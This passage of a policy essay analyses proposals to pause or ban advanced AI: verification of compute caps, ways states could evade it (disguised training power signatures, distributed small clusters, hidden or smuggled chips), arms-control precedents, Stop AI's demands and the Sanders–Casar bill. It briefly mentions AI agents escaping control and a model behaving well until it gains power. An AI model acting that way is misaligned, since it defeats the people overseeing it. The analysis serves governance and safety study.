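Campaigners reply that neither country gains from a system that nobody can control. If a Chinese superintelligence would kill everyone in China too, a secret project to build one would be a terrible mistake, and each side could trust the other's self-interest. The payoffs used earlier for two companies show what this reply requires. Suppose that a country values winning the race alone at 6 and a joint pause at 3, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the figure MIRI often uses. If L is the size of the loss in a catastrophe,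 racing while the other side pauses is worth:

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × L

This is less than 3 only if L is greater than 24, which is four times the value of winning. A leader who thinks of human extinction would surely put the loss higher than that, though one who imagines a serious but limited accident might not. If a leader puts the risk at 1%, L would have to be almost 300.

The reply is also much stronger for superintelligence than for the models the treaty would forbid. A run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would produce a model weaker than many that companies already sell. A government could expect to control such a model and gain from it, and might convince itself that a small violation endangered nobody. With a cap as low as MIRI's, it could therefore be tempted to cheat long before it was close to building an AI it feared.

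## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

Critics of a pause often say nobody could enforce one, because a government or company could keep training models in secret and might continue even if others caught it. If the critics are right, the treaties that PauseAI and MIRI want would mainly restrain the countries that obey them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying.

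*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits verification into three tasks: watching the chips that governments have declared, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as training a dangerous model takes less and less compute. This admission is notable because their employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns for a treaty. The paper does not analyse a fourth task, stopping cheating once it is detected.

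### Why campaigners focus on chips

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-speed memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count almost every new AI chip. MIRI's draft would stop production at any factory inspectors could not monitor.

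China is building its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so inspectors would need access there too. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed.

Big data centres are also easy to spot. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI catalogue of methods, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). A site that size normally needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

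It is much easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it identified the buildings housing only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch didn't match to an owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

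### The methods and their gaps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The table adds the methods in MIRI's draft.

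| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that never arrive at a declared site | Chips sold earlier without good records | Sales records exist, but no international register |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips or tampering at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | Routine for nuclear plants, not for AI |
| Satellites and aircraft | Large buildings with unusual cooling or power lines | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
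| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Small sites and private generators | Yes, if power companies cooperate |
| Power meters and network taps | Undeclared training at a declared site | Well-disguised work, and all other sites | In research |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has computed | Older chips, or chips that a state has tampered with | Partly, but not secure enough |
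| Rerunning declared work | False reports about a training run | Work that nobody declared | In research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams | Yes |
| Intelligence services | Purchases, messages and secret sites | Well-guarded projects | Yes |

Methods that depend on people are the most readily available because they need no new technology. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbids them to report a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. These promises would help an engineer who can travel more than one who works inside a guarded military site or whose relatives cannot leave the country.

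The technical methods are less mature. Baker and colleagues conclude that cheats will probably be able to get around chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues expect good security features to take two to five years to develop, and more time to reach the chips in use. Until then, they would rely on inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside the data centres. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

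Cutting the power to declared sites makes verification there fairly robust, since an inspector can confirm that a building has no power even if nobody can confirm what its chips compute. However, hospitals, banks and ordinary users lose whatever service the chips were providing.

### Telling training from ordinary use

MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models, but the same chips can train new ones. An owner could declare that a data centre runs a chatbot and train a forbidden model there at night.

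Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does, so inspectors could limit it by requiring slow cables between them. Training also gives power use a rhythm, because in ordinary training all the chips compute together and then pause to share results about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that looks for this rhythm using a meter outside the owner's control. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also at least roughly doubled the compute needed. The detector has not been tested in a real data centre, since all the power readings came from a simulation.

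Measuring how much hidden work a site has done is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same researchers tested Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that the energy used per operation varies widely with the type of calculation. An owner can therefore do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's official capacity over that time. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to about 6% when the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions.

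Reinforcement learning could make training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model spends much of that kind of training producing answers. Slow cables would also hinder a cheat less if the training method needed little communication, and researchers are already developing such methods.

These checks apply only where inspectors have installed the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that devices that record chip activity give no information about data centres that lack them.

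### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site is recognisable because they need large water-based cooling systems, which are rare on small buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

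Smaller data centres are harder to identify from their cooling equipment or electricity records. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The container uses no more power than many mid-sized businesses.

The risk from a secret site depends on the compute cap. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% use, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Dividing a cap by that number gives how many H100s a secret site would need to reach the cap within a year.

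| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a year | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | About 80 | Fits in a container |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI) | About 800 | Resembles many commercial buildings |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 8,000 | Near the limit of satellite detection |
| 10^27 FLOP (Keep the Future Human) | About 80,000 | Hard to hide |

The strictest caps are the hardest to verify. A treaty could probably detect a secret run of 10^27 FLOP with existing methods, but satellites could miss a run of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI can reply that it deliberately set its cap low and that a small breach would not produce a superintelligence. That is a good answer while dangerous models need far more than 10^24 FLOP, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve.

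These estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. With concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A government could put chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, or build its own power supply. Naval reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 for open sites rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

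In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a hidden data center is less likely to be built on the seabed than underground or at a disguised site on land, mainly because large clusters need constant repair by technicians.

### Sixteen chips in a back room

MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which somebody could use for secret training. At 40% utilization, sixteen chips capable of 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A training run's length is its total FLOP divided by this speed. The last column instead follows Scher and colleagues, who expect 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the H100's speed.

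| Training run | One cluster | Ten clusters together | One cluster, on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (needs approval) | 18 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 18 days | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap) | 5 years | 6 months | 2 years |

One cluster is a poor way to break the cap, because it would take five years, or about two on MIRI's assumptions, and the model would be out of date by then. Ten clusters are more worrying, because they could reach the cap in six months, or about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions, for about $5 million at 2025 prices. Each site would be small enough to escape registration. The draft forbids networking exempt clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would first have to learn that the ten sites were working together.

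Training one model across distant clusters used to be impractical. In ordinary training, the chips share their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, an update is about 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while the step itself may take only a second or so. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that lets clusters train separately for a while and then merge their results. It needed about 500 times less communication in their tests. With 500 one-second steps between exchanges, a 160-second wait is tolerable.

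In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s spread across three continents. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, the standard estimate, gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is well below the cap MIRI proposes but above the level at which its proposal would require approval. The company worked openly, so the run does not show that a group could do the same in secret. It also used only a few clusters, which were well connected.

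Memory is another constraint, because in the simplest version every site must hold a full copy of the model and the data used to adjust it. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold about 80 billion parameters. That is close to the model size suited to a run of 10^24 FLOP, so memory would hinder a much larger project more than one at the cap.

Investigators could look for regular bursts of traffic between the sites, or for one buyer behind ten chip purchases. Neither method would work well against a careful group with good encryption and several front companies. The draft therefore also restricts research on distributed training. This restriction would slow the spread of better methods, but methods already published would remain available.

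### Smuggled chips

The United States has tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China for several years, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Even 100,000 of these chips, assembled in one place, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month.

A treaty would change the incentives, though. Smugglers now hide chips from the American government, but Chinese buyers have little reason to hide them from Beijing. If China joined a treaty, it would have to find and declare the smuggled chips, which its police could do far more easily than American customs officers can. But Beijing might declare most of them and keep some, and American records might not expose the omission because smugglers falsify the paperwork.

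A chip register would help most with chips made after it began. Factories could record each chip and inspectors could confirm its arrival, so new smuggling would leave a gap in the records. For existing chips, MIRI proposes sting operations against traders, searches of repair shops and payments to owners who hand chips over. It also proposes buying broken chips so that nobody could repair them for a secret cluster.

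### Research is harder to check than hardware

Without limits on research, better algorithms would keep reducing the amount of hardware needed to violate a halt. But those limits would be hard to verify, because algorithm research doesn't need the transmission lines or produce the heat that can reveal a large data center. A small team could develop a new algorithm on office computers and record it in a few pages of notes.

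The interviews, job checks and auditors in MIRI's draft could expose a laboratory of several hundred people. But a scientist whose government ordered the secret work would have strong reason to lie, especially since the draft lets that government send an observer to the interview.

AI models that do research make a ban on research harder to verify. Inspectors can interview scientists, but a company might give the banned work to copies of a model it is legally allowed to run. Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether somebody is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. Now that the leading labs use AI in their own research, this may be the most important gap in verification.

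The owner of a secret discovery would still have to confirm that it worked. Hardware inspectors would have another chance to notice if benefiting from the discovery required a large training run, but probably not if it worked on a few dozen chips.

### Arms control that worked

Campaigners point to arms control as evidence that hostile governments can check on one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and thousands of seals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production sites and destroyed most of them under verification.

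START I is perhaps the best example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991, after nine years of negotiations, and agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces to 6,000 counted warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each. They exchanged the coordinates of their weapons and diagrams of the sites. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and each country gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, with the information needed to read it. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty took effect in 1994, but Russia and the United States both met the limits by the 2001 deadline.

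The treaty shows that rivals will accept intrusive inspections when both want the result. But AI chips are harder to monitor than long-range missiles because they are smaller and, unlike missiles, have many lawful uses. There is also more to gain from cheating on an AI halt. A single secret project could matter a great deal if it succeeded, whereas a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance when each side had thousands of warheads.

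### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency begin inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two concealed waste sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the treaty.

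The inspectors had found the discrepancy within a year, but nobody could make North Korea comply. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994 and held back partly because it feared a devastating war in Korea. A deal that year froze the reactor for about eight years and then collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iraq exposed a different weakness in nuclear inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites while it worked towards a bomb elsewhere. The agency's members responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness, because a country could train models at undeclared ones.

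An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that verifying AI behaviour "is possible, but it is not trivial". The nuclear record supports that judgement for large, known sites, but is less reassuring about small sites or what happens after a violation.

### Inspections and sanctions

Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation. The suspected country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime.

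A challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice would work against a large data centre, which nobody can empty in a day, but 16 H100s fit in two servers that could be driven away in a van. The United States and China also sit on the council, so either would learn of a request to inspect it before the 24 hours began. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members did not request a single challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The threat may have been enough to deter cheats, or governments may have been reluctant to accuse one another.

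The council could respond to a violation by demanding closer monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. A ban on chip sales could hurt a country that depends on imports, but it would not affect the chips already in that country.

Sanctions are also slow compared with training. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted the main limits on it in 2015. In the five days that a suspect has to answer a complaint, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could use about seventeen times the compute that MIRI's cap allows. It could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Sanctions might still deter a government that expects to be caught, but they could not interrupt a run in progress.

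### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the draft therefore allows "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre. It could act against other members, countries that never joined and countries that have left. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the member must try other measures first. It must also explain its purpose publicly, avoid harming civilians where practical and stop once the threat is gone.

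Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a moratorium. He added that countries should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Critics object that such a policy could start the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A country with nuclear weapons might retaliate for an attack on its territory. MIRI's draft commits members not to treat a proper Protective Action as provocation or retaliate against it, but this clause cannot bind countries outside the treaty, and a member under attack might ignore it. The evidence could also be wrong, since small data centres look much like ordinary buildings. A single member may decide to strike, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards.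 Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

MIRI replies that governments which understood the danger might attack a rogue project even without a treaty, and that a treaty makes this less likely by giving them inspections and other ways to settle disputes first. It also expects clear warnings to deter cheats. Scher and colleagues say data centres can probably be shut down with little harm to people nearby. They cite two attacks on Iran's nuclear programme: the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which wrecked centrifuges around 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on nuclear sites in June 2025.

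These examples show that states do use force against dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea's neighbours and the United States were more cautious when the likely result was a major war. An attack on a data centre in China, Russia or the United States would be far more dangerous than any example on MIRI's list.

The strength of MIRI's reply also depends on how certain the attacker is. Suppose a completed superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a suspected site has a 20% chance of producing one. Destroying the site would then remove a risk of at most 2%, and less if the owner has a second site. A government would have to compare that with the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If it were nearly certain about both the site and the danger, as Yudkowsky is about the danger, a strike could remove a much larger risk. A run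 slightly above 10^24 FLOP wouldn't make anyone that certain, so force is a poor way to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

If the United States or China cheated, a more believable penalty would be for the other to resume training. The draft leaves both countries with their existing chips, so either could resume within days. The cheater would then gain only the lead it had built up in secret, which gives both sides a strong reason to find violations early. But carrying out the threat would end the halt and put the two countries back in a race.

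## Stop AI's permanent ban

Stop AI, an American protest group, wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence and to destroy powerful models that companies already sell. MIRI's draft treaty is also severe, but the last stage of MIRI's plan is a safely built superintelligence, which Stop AI rules out.

### The demands

In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to do the following:

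- Shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy the existing ones and ban their development permanently. A model counts as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4.
- Disband any company devoted solely to building such models, and close the relevant division of any other company.
- Track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off companies that try to build general-purpose AI.
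- Create a US federal agency whose members understand AI at an expert level, gain nothing from its development, and believe that controlling an AGI is impossible.
- Ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and destroy whatever already exists.

Further bans would cover mass surveillance and censorship, the open release of large models, and uses where biased training data make AI do more harm than good, such as some insurance decisions. Members of a profession could also vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs.

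Stop AI wants the halt to begin immediately and be permanent. It would start with the United States, where it says all the leading companies are, and then turn to China and Russia. It has "faith" that people there will want the same thing, and promises to help them peacefully resist their governments if those governments refuse.

The ban on generated media addresses much more than the danger of extinction. Read literally, it covers machine translation, automatic captions and the synthetic voices of people who have lost their own. Stop AI's reasons include scams, fake messages from politicians, sexual images of children and the use of artists' work without permission. Governments could forbid most of these directly. The proposal also warns that readers cannot know whether an AI wrote it. If so, officials would have no reliable way to identify the content they are supposed to destroy.

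Stop AI's strangest demand is that the agency's officials must believe AI cannot be controlled. Stop AI calls this the most important requirement, because officials who thought control was possible might fail to enforce the ban. But an agency that excludes everyone with doubts could not notice if it was wrong, and it would be a poor judge even of the evidence for its own position.

The group also says polls show that a majority already wants AI development to stop. The 2023 polls it cites found that 72% of Americans wanted development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. Both positions are milder than stopping development, and much milder than destroying GPT-4.

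### What has changed since 2025

Stop AI wrote the proposal in August 2024 and edited it in February 2025. Two of its co-founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, left the group later in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The group has kept its central demand since they left. In February 2026, *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) described the goal as a permanent and binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence. Later that year, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* also reported a demand for a "permanent, international ban".

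Stop AI's public message has become broader. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser, told Morgan that the group now talks more about weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, and does not want the message "to be all doom". In January 2026, the group's social media profile called for a permanent global ban on superintelligence and did not mention AGI. Taken alone, that wording would still allow GPT-4 and many stronger models. It may only be a shorter slogan, since Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that members were still calling for a full stop to AGI as well when Kaufmyn went on trial for blocking OpenAI's entrance.

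### The argument for "never"

In a press release of July 2025, Stop AI (2025) gave its reasoning in a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. No experiment can show that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever.
2. If such a system turned out to be unsafe, the result could be human extinction, which nobody can undo.
3. When the possible harm is irreversible, developers must demonstrate absolute safety before they build.
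4. Therefore nobody should ever build it.

The claim about experiments is correct, and simple arithmetic shows how far short they would fall. If a system carries the same independent risk p of catastrophe each year, its chance of running for N years without one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3 ÷ N, with 95% confidence. To show that the risk is below 0.002% per year, the limit Otto Barten suggested for his conditional treaty, testers would need about 150,000 years of safe operation. Running 150,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because every copy could share the same flaw. An AI might also behave well until it had the power to do otherwise.

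But no experiment can show that anything will stay safe forever, so this premise is hardly specific to AI. Engineers usually combine tests with an understanding of why a system works. Researchers lack that understanding of frontier models today, which is a good reason not to trust the models yet. Stop AI needs the stronger claim that researchers will never gain that understanding, and being unable to prove safety now does not establish this.

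Extinction would be final, but it is less clear that the first serious mistake would cause it. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of control, and people recovered from it within days. Stop AI can answer that recovery was possible only because the agents were weaker than the people chasing them, and that people would get no second chance against a superintelligence. This argument supports banning superintelligence much better than it supports destroying GPT-4, which people have used since 2023 without losing control of it. The group connects the two demands through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and quickly produces superintelligence. The leading labs now use AI in their research, so this worry has become more realistic, but it concerns models far stronger than GPT-4.

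The press release cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers as putting the chance that AGI would cause extinction at 19%. That figure is the average answer to one version of the question, which only some of the researchers received and which also counted permanent disempowerment. The median answer to that version was 10%.

### Whether any technology meets the standard

No technology has ever been completely safe. Regulators accept some deaths from vaccines, aircraft and reactors because the harm is limited and the benefits are larger. Stop AI can fairly say that extinction is different, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

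A few earlier projects raised fears of global catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, physicists examined fears that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing so. Both projects went ahead on a strong argument from well-understood physics, without an experiment proving they would be safe forever. Nobody has a comparable argument that superintelligence would be safe, so the high stakes justify asking for far better evidence than AI companies can offer today.

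Demanding certainty that AGI is safe isn't justified, because a permanent ban can't meet that standard either. No experiment can show that a world without AGI will stay safe forever from pandemics, nuclear war or an asteroid, and advanced AI might help prevent some of these. If any chance of extinction is unacceptable, then both building AGI and banning it are unacceptable. The decision therefore requires comparing the risks, and the answer may change as researchers learn more. This supports not building AGI until there is much better evidence that it is safe, which is close to PauseAI's position.

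### From 10^25 to 10^12 operations

As a first step, Stop AI wants governments to destroy every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount it gives for GPT-4. PauseAI uses the same threshold but doesn't apply it to existing models. Stop AI expects better algorithms to make this limit obsolete, which has already happened. DeepSeek-R1 is more capable than the original GPT-4, but MIRI estimates that its training used far less compute than the limit.

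To stay ahead of such progress, the group proposes a second limit of 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower than the first. The group appears to have confused the total number of operations used in training, which the limit would cap, with a computer's speed. The proposal equates the limit with "1 teraFLOP" and calls it similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs", but Watson's figure is 8 × 10^13 operations *per second*. At full speed, Watson would have reached the proposed limit in about an eightieth of a second, and an H100 reaches it in about a millisecond.

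Almost no neural network would be legal. Beginners often train a small network to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images. If the network has 100,000 parameters, one pass through the images takes about 6 × 100,000 × 60,000 = 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP, so training would exceed the limit on the 28th pass. The other figures in the table are rough estimates.

| Neural network | Training compute | Multiple of the 10^12 limit |
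|---|---|---|
| Beginner's digit recogniser, 28 passes | 10^12 FLOP | 1 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 500,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 billion |
| GPT-4, by Stop AI's figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10 trillion |

Stop AI's lower limit would rule out nearly all tools that work in a single field, although the group says the limit would leave room for them and that it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI. Speech recognition, fraud detection and the software that reads medical scans all depend on networks far above 10^12 FLOP. The group expects disruption and would phase these systems out, preferably quickly, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". Inspectors could not enforce the limit because an ordinary laptop can reach it in seconds.

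A corrected version might allow as much computing as Watson could have done in a year, about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is between the two thresholds in Miotti's treaty and close to what AlphaFold 2 needed. The cap would be strict, but it would fit the group's stated aim of keeping specialised tools.

### The cost of never building it

The main objection to a permanent ban is that people would never get whatever benefits advanced AI could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger of such AI widely known, gives the most detailed version. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could find cures for disease and ageing.

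His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when:

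(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, which holds when x is below 33%. The 19% in Stop AI's press release is still below that limit, so on these assumptions the group's own figure counts against its ban.

Waiting can still make sense. In a second model, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people keep dying of other causes at 2.5% a year. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about nine years when the initial risk is 50%, about eight months when it is 20%, and none when it is 5%. Under this model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. Stop AI believes something like this, since it calls the control problem impossible to solve, so the two sides disagree mainly about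 whether the problem can be solved.

Bostrom also points out that waiting would harm some people more than others. The old and the sick may die before a delayed launch, while a healthy young person can wait for a safer one. He favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system.

### Replies to Bostrom

These calculations count only people alive today, so they give no weight to the loss of all future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complained that Bostrom had assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would defend this viewpoint only as one part of a fuller view, not as the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

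The acceptable risk varies widely with such choices. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more. However, counting future people does not clearly favour a permanent ban. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, but a permanent ban would deny the benefits to every later generation too, rather than just postpone them.

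Another reply is that people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. In the press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants powerful tools that help cure diseases and considers smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also looks to controllable tools for better health and prosperity. This weakens Bostrom's case, because the ban would then prevent only the benefits that specialised tools could not provide, though nobody knows how large those are. AlphaFold 2 helps biologists understand proteins, but it has not cured ageing. Stop AI cannot easily use this reply while it defends a limit that forbids AlphaFold 2.

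The reply about consent fits the group better. A patient agrees to surgery, but nobody has asked most people whether they accept the risk of superintelligence. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at a Stop AI press conference, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Stuart Russell told AFP, in remarks that Morgan quotes, that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The lack of consent is a strong objection to letting a few companies decide, but a dying patient who would accept the risk has not consented to a permanent ban either, and future generations cannot consent to either policy. The need for consent is a reason to let the public decide, and the public might later change its mind.

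### A ban and a pause that never ends

If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, PauseAI's pause would be nearly the same as Stop AI's permanent ban, because nobody could ever meet the condition for ending it. The proposals would differ if somebody found a convincing way to control one. PauseAI's agency would have to examine it, while Stop AI's officials would hold their jobs only because they believed no solution could exist.

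A permanent ban has some practical advantages. Companies that expect a pause to end have a reason to stockpile chips and lobby the regulator, which might then approve a dangerous system by mistake. A permanent ban removes much of that incentive. It is also clearer, since nobody has to define what would count as proof of safety.

Permanent bans and temporary pauses differ less in practice than in activists' slogans. A later government could repeal a permanent ban, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban" if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a prohibition on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI until a new regulator is ready. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the prohibition as permanent.

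## The bill to ban superintelligence in the United States

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building superintelligence and make companies pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules for it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March.

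### The pause and the new department

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. PauseAI uses the same threshold. The largest training runs already exceed it, so every leading company would have to stop work on its next model. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

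The bill would let companies resume once the department's officials had finished their rules, even if researchers knew no more about controlling AI than before. PauseAI would keep its halt in place until developers could guarantee safety. The department's rules might be strict, but a president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and have it issue weak ones, while one who wanted the pause to last could leave posts empty.

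Even a willing president would need time to set up the AI department. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it mostly took over existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire scarce experts, and federal rules often take more than a year to write. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would instead have the existing Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI, which could probably start sooner.

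After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials might be unable to destroy a system that could disempower humanity, so the bill depends mainly on the earlier checks.

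### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

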